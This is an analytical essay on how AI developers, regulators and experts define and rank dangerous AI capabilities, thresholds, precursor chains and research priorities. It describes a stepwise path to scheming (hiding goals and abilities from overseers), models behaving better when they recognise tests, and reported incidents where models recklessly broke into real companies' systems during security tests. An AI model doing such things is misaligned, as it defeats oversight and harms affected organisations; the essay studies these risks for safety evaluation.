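The EU Code names four main risks, including loss of control, and has a longer list of capabilities that could contribute to them. OpenAI's "under research" group is for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's conditions for tracking.

Weapons and AI development appear in every column, and cyber-offence is missing only from Anthropic's threat models. Political strategy has no separate entry in any of the later documents, perhaps because it overlaps with persuasion and planning and is hard to test.

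The companies disagree most about persuasion. OpenAI tracked it from 2023 until 2025, when it limited tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic had left persuasion out of its 2024 policy because it thought the capability wasn't well enough understood. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation a few months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

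Self-proliferation lost ground too. In 2024 Anthropic turned it from a threshold that required stronger safeguards into a checkpoint that prompted more testing.

A capability can be removed from a list because it is hard to measure or because another department deals with it, so its removal does not mean that it is harmless.

### Starting from the capability

A list that starts from known threat models will miss any harm that nobody has thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a method meant to reduce this problem by also starting from the AI model and working towards possible harms. The method comes from nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the estimates. An AI model has no separate parts of this kind, so the method breaks it down by its "aspects" instead.

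The branches of the taxonomy of hazards include capabilities, domain knowledge, such as chemistry, and affordances, which are the opportunities that a system's surroundings give it. Assessors go through the branches, ask what harm each aspect could enable or trigger, and trace the possible effects on society. In the self-copying example, exploiting security flaws is a capability and an internet connection is an affordance. The model is more dangerous with the connection, so a list of capabilities alone isn't enough to determine the risk.

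The assessors then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands. Suppose they put the chance of a harm at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year, and the damage at between $1 billion and $10 billion. The expected damage is then between $1 million and $100 million a year. That range is wide, but it still separates this harm from one that would cost a few thousand dollars.

It may not be possible to place new kinds of harm even in broad bands. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points out that there is little historical evidence and that models may behave differently in tests and in use. It describes a guide that recommends making society more resilient rather than relying only on predictions. This seems sensible for a government, but a developer still has to decide whether to release a particular model.

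### How do developers word their thresholds?

Developers usually make that decision with capability thresholds. These are some examples, in paraphrase:

| Threshold | A model reaches it if |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "High" | It gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, "Critical" | It can do AI research by itself at a superhuman level, or it makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
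| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | It can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI's help doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve |

Signatories to the EU Code set their own levels, but the levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The requirement for a higher level addresses a complaint about early company policies, which sometimes left the highest thresholds undefined.

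Vague wording was another complaint. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's first framework that experts could reasonably interpret in different ways. The British government had recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

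### What shows that a model has reached one?

The most direct evidence of whether a model crosses a threshold about helping people is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without. If 30% succeed with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Someone still has to decide whether that counts as "meaningful". In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited concerning results from biological uplift trials as a reason for the company's strong safeguards.

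To test whether a model has reached a threshold for autonomous research, developers can give it long research tasks, but good models soon solve most of the tasks available. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended project, chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this conclusion also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

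When tests can no longer show whether a model has a dangerous capability, developers may ask their staff. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models, including Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evidence about capability came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Assuming the 16 were a random sample, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed even if all 16 had said that the model couldn't do their work.

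METR (2026) also criticised the survey's framing and its coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

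Anthropic's current research threshold contains a number, which ought to make it easier to apply. In practice it has been difficult:

- In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition after readers found the wording about doubling unclear.
- On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
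- On 9 November, Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but that this was uncertain.
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. Acting on a forecast makes sense if the purpose is early warning, but a forecast is very different from a threshold that anyone with the same information could check. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data and found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure. The judgment is difficult partly because no capability index is known to have the equal intervals that "doubling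 the pace" requires.

### What happens after a model reaches a threshold?

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release if a model reaches "High", and also during development if it reaches "Critical". X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused parts of Astra's development after the model crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the finished model the following month, so crossing the threshold delayed the model but did not block it.

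Anthropic's rules have changed more. Before version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model only if its capabilities were well below the thresholds, or if stronger safeguards were in place and a further assessment showed the safeguards were enough. In the current version, the thresholds appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry.

Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that version 3 abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors carry on, which is a reason to want industry-wide rules. But until such rules exist, outsiders have fewer commitments to hold Anthropic to.

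The policy also changes often. Anthropic (2026) lists four revisions between April and July, and the August risk report used updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing two of the company's reports has to check whether a change in a model's status came from the model or from a new threshold.

### Precursory capabilities

By the time a model reaches a threshold for a dangerous capability, it may be too late to build safeguards. Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore propose watching for precursory capabilities, which are simpler skills that the dangerous one requires. They compare an AI model to a thief who wants to rob a vault. The thief must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires good hand-eye coordination.

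Their main example is scheming, in which a model secretly and strategically pursues aims that its developer doesn't share. A simplified version of their chain is:

1. The model can reason about itself and achieve goals.
2. It can work out that people may affect it and that it can influence them.
3. It can work out that its goals differ from theirs and that they have power over it.
4. It can see that it is more likely to succeed if they don't find out.
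5. It can act secretly, hide its abilities and pretend to share their goals.
6. It can do this under strong oversight, and then without anyone noticing.

A developer that detected the third step could start preparing for the fifth. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as they find it, and before releasing the model. At the time, companies tended to publish such results when they released a model or later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its safety assessment until August.

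Pistillo later proposed that standards bodies agree on one chain for each dangerous capability, so that all companies would test for the same things. One objection is that AI changes too fast for this. An international standard usually takes about three years, and if time horizons kept doubling every 129 days, models would be completing tasks about 360 times as long by the time it was ready. Pistillo responds by suggesting that the work start with whatever experts already agree on and that an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, write a first version.

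Fast progress also shortens the warning time. Suppose a precursor appears when models can do eight-hour tasks and the dangerous capability appears when they can do 32-hour tasks. At the same rate, developers would have about eight and a half months to prepare, or no time if one new model acquired both.

### Is every link necessary?

A chain of precursor capabilities is most useful if each precursor is necessary, because a developer can then rule out the dangerous capability by showing that a model lacks one of them. If a precursor is merely helpful, its absence makes the dangerous capability less likely but doesn't rule it out.

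The vault example raises doubts, because a thief who can't pick locks could bribe a guard. Pistillo and Stix also make the weaker claim that a thief with locksmithing skills is "more effective" than one without them, which doesn't mean the robbery would otherwise be impossible.

A model that lacks a capability needed to cause harm can still be misused, because the person using it can supply what it lacks. Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that a model could leave some steps to humans or to other AI systems. In the self-copying example, a model with a 1% chance of avoiding shutdown is much more dangerous if a human accomplice can manage that step half the time.

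Scheming supports the theory better, because deliberately hiding aims from people seems, almost by definition, to require some idea that they might interfere. But a model can also get past its overseers without scheming. If training happens to reward behaviour that a monitor overlooks, the model may learn that behaviour without reasoning about the monitor.

Intuitions about which capabilities must come first are also unreliable for AI. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can do research mathematics but often miscounts the objects in a picture.

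Researchers could test a proposed link between two skills by looking for models that have the later skill without the earlier one. A single clear case would show that the earlier skill isn't necessary. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and two unrelated skills may always appear in the same order because one is harder. A stronger test would be to train the earlier skill out of a model and see whether it also loses the later one.

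Even if the chain of steps to scheming is sound, a model at the fifth step, near the end, can hide its abilities. Failing a test then no longer shows that the model lacks them, so useful warnings have to come before that step.

### When limited capability is the main reassurance

Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for a developer's reasoning that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Anthropic began its August 2026 case about misalignment with one, claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It then argued that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe.

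In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

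The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

METR had also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That review assessed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the company's models.

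An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the model tends to behave. Suppose a developer will accept at most a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe from some use of a model. If at most one in 1,000 of the model's attempts to cause a catastrophe would succeed, the developer doesn't need to know how often it would make such an attempt.

Now suppose a later model would succeed half the time. The developer has to show that the chance of the model making an attempt and getting past the safeguards is no more than one in 500. With no safeguards, the developer would need about 1,500 realistic tests without a single attempt to be 95% confident of this. If safeguards reliably stopped nine attempts in ten, about 150 tests would be enough. The developer therefore has to rely on the model's propensities and on safeguards for the reassurance that limited capability used to provide,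 and these were the parts of Anthropic's case that the METR reviewers found unconvincing.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is also getting harder. METR's tests couldn't establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities, and Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### Measuring what models would try to do

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues called for testing both whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. The EU Code likewise lists propensities alongside capabilities, including a model's tendency to seek power and to resist changes to its goals. In June, METR (2026) asked separately what AI agents could do and whether they would attempt harmful actions. To help answer the second question, it rated real incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and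 how deceptive the agent had been.

Incidents show propensities that tests might miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but hadn't tried to conceal their actions. Checking the models against the chain to scheming would not have predicted this behavior, because recklessness doesn't require a secret aim.

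Such incidents are rare and easy to overlook. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and found three of the four incidents. The company found the fourth in records the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million records without finding another as serious. Most of the records came from tests and training rather than ordinary use, so they are useful evidence mainly about how the models behaved in those settings.

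Deliberate tests of propensity have a different weakness. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may do this more often than the company believes. More tests won't help if the model can recognise all of them.

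## What do experts rank first, and should safety research follow?

Developers and regulators seldom rank the dangerous capabilities they list, but people who fund or do safety research have to decide where to start. In one recent survey, experts ranked "dangerous capabilities" as the most severe AI risk. In another, experts rated work on anticipating such capabilities highest among areas of safety research. But neither ranking contains the information needed to determine where additional funding would do the most good.

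### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them clear up misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to whoever has the highest status. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

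The 24 risks come from a database at MIT whose makers had sorted more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
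|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

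In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert divides 100 points among five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5, giving them 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points. The risk's mean severity is the average level weighted by those points, which is 2.55. The 5 points on the highest level represent a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

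| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

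Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: three from the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

The last column is an uncertain estimate of how much good the right measures could do. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigations short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The chance of catastrophe also fell furthest for risks that started high, which had the most room to fall, so the researchers can't tell whether the experts thought those risks were easier to reduce.

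### What can the ranking support?

The top three risks tie to two decimal places, and their intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap heavily, so the ranking can't support much of a distinction between first place and third. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed or how far off they all might be.

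The order changed when the researchers asked all the experts, not just the specialists in each risk, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, while dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but 20th by severity. Specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects, and non-specialists may pick risks that have been in the news.

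"Dangerous capabilities" is also too broad a category to guide a laboratory. Its definition includes eight of the nine capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list, from deception to self-proliferation, so its first-place ranking does not help someone decide whether to study deception or cyber-offence. Saeri and colleagues reply that a finer division would have asked too much of the experts, who were already rating 24 risks under two scenarios and answering questions about who was vulnerable and who was responsible.

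The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm people cause by deliberately using AI, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and misaligned systems. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or countries, is mostly a cause of other risks on the list.

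MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the percentages into one overall figure. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 described the same event, the chance would be 10%.

The percentages are averages of experts' beliefs. An average of 21.5% could mean that every expert said 21.5%, or that a fifth said 80% and the rest about 7%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes are, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as dangerous capabilities.

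They also acknowledge that their experts aren't trained forecasters. Earlier studies found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The researchers respond that telling 24 technical risks apart takes specialist knowledge, and that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. The first point is a fair defence of the ranking, but the second is a weak defence of the percentages, because estimates of 2% and 20% also agree to within an order of magnitude.

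The harm scale is also a problem because it puts a million deaths at the same level as a loss of $100 billion, which equates each death with $100,000. That level, level 5, also includes a lasting authoritarian regime, which Saeri and colleagues suggest might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Financial harm can therefore reach the top level without causing what most people would call a catastrophe. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep losses from biased AI below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. So a 10% chance of "catastrophe" may mean something very different for discrimination than for bioweapons.

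Another expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm AI adds. The distinction matters most for harms such as environmental damage, which was already severe without AI.

Averaging the severity levels adds another distortion. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of "negligible" and "catastrophic" harm. If the harm is financial, the first costs at most $100 million, while the second costs at least $50 billion on average. This helps explain how false information scored within 0.05 points of dangerous capabilities even though the experts thought it much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

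After testing the scale on six experts, the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. They say that any scale covering so many kinds of harm will involve difficult judgments, and that a better one would need its own Delphi study. This is reasonable, but it limits their conclusions. They argue that other industries would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable, but they also note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The study is good evidence that many specialists are very worried about a broad group of risks, but it doesn't reliably show how those risks rank against each other.

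### Which research looks most promising?

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about research instead of risks. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Fifty-three took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

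- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two average scores to get what they call an area's promise, which can be at most 25. These are the top six areas, along with one that came much lower:

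| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
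| 5 | Testing for cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 | 4 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

According to the researchers, eight of the top ten areas would help society avoid being caught unprepared by dangerous capabilities. Six of these involve evaluations, one is forecasting and one is monitoring agents. The other two areas are the security of systems with many agents and managing conflicts between values.

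The respondents may well have thought that developers can't guard against capabilities they haven't noticed. The survey's design also favoured evaluations. A team with $10 million and two years can build a test and show that it works, while securing a company's whole computing infrastructure takes longer and costs more. Access control got the same importance score as testing for deception but ranked 44th. Because the list had separate entries for several kinds of evaluation, respondents who favoured evaluations in general could push several of them into the top ten.

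O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put expensive and long-term work at a disadvantage. They recommend larger, multi-year programmes for security research that scored high on importance and low on tractability. The survey was anonymous, so they couldn't check whether respondents had favoured their own fields.

Most areas received only a few ratings. Forecasting would have dropped from first place to third if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The result for detecting hidden capabilities is more reliable, since 16 people rated it and they agreed unusually closely.

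Neither score accounts for side effects. One respondent worried that research on forecasting capabilities would also help developers improve them, which could cancel out the benefit to safety.

### From the worst risk to the next dollar

Saeri and colleagues ranked risks by how dangerous they seemed and didn't ask how easy the risks would be to reduce. They suggest that if nobody knows how to reduce a terrible risk, the right response may be to restrict the use of AI or slow its development.

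A funder who wants to prevent as much harm as possible needs to know what extra work would achieve. One way to estimate this is to multiply three quantities:

risk prevented per dollar = size of risk × (share of risk prevented ÷ percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending ÷ dollars)

The middle term measures tractability. The last measures neglect, because an extra dollar increases funding by a larger percentage when the problem receives little money.

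Suppose risk A has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and risk B has a 15% chance. The world spends $400 million a year on A and $20 million on B, and each doubling of spending would prevent a tenth of either risk. A funder has another $10 million:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 20% | 15% |
| Current spending | $400 million | $20 million |
| Increase in spending from another $10 million | 2.5% | 50% |
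| Share of the risk prevented | 0.36% | 5.8% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | 0.07 points | 0.88 points |

The $10 million does about 12 times as much good if it goes to B, the less dangerous risk. This doesn't mean B should get more than A in total. As spending on B grows, each extra dollar achieves less, and once that spending reaches $300 million, another dollar would do equal good on either risk.

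Timing can narrow the gap. Suppose each catastrophe is equally likely in any of the next five years, and that research on A would take effect after one year but research on B only after four. The money would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points if spent on A and 0.18 if spent on B. If B were also harder to reduce, so that doubling the spending prevented only 2% of the risk instead of 10%, B's figure would fall to 0.04 and A would be the better choice.

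Real funders have to guess most of these numbers, and the guesses go out of date. One expert in the Delphi study thought it conservative to expect that by 2030 models would reliably finish tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours. A year later, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week, although that measure requires only a 50% success rate. Research that takes four years to produce results looks less attractive if the danger could arrive within two years.

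Funding projects in order of rank can fail to produce the best set, even if the ranking is perfect. Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that this can happen when the projects' benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, suppose two tests would catch exactly the same failures, and either would reduce the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, while a third project would reduce a different risk by three. A funder who can afford two projects would get a reduction of five points from the two tests, but eight from one test and the third project. The research survey ranks cyber evaluations fifth and quantifying cyber threats ninth, and these may well overlap.

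Some risks also need remedies other than safety research. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards can't resolve problems caused by market structure, such as the concentration of power. A race between developers may need regulation or an international agreement. An interpretability researcher can't do much about either problem, and may do more good by working on a lower-ranked risk that suits their skills.

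It seems sensible to use a ranking of risks to check that a research programme covers every serious danger, but to choose projects by what each would add.

### Do funders use these rankings?

Capability lists affect what people test for. Company frameworks and the EU Code turn entries on such lists into evaluations, and Google DeepMind based its Kaggle competition on its own list of faculties. But DeepMind mostly chose faculties that lacked good tests, so its selection reflects how neglected they were more than how dangerous they are.

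The link between rankings and grants is harder to establish. O'Brien and colleagues describe several grants and calls for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, in areas that ranked well in their survey. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of safety research, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. It also awarded $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, and in April 2025 it asked for proposals to improve capability evaluations.

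These can't be responses to the survey's ranking, which was published in May 2025, and the researchers don't trace them to any other ranking. Funders and survey respondents may have reached similar views independently, or available grants may have influenced what respondents considered promising.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments officially prioritize the research gaps they identified. The MIT team that ran the Delphi study plans to examine public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether their responses are proportionate to the experts' concerns. Even a close match would not show that the ranking had influenced the companies.

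If funders did follow such rankings, someone would still have to check whether their decisions improved. Organisations in fields from terrorism to road building have used risk matrices, which are tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into priorities. But *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that little research had rigorously tested whether these tables led to better decisions.
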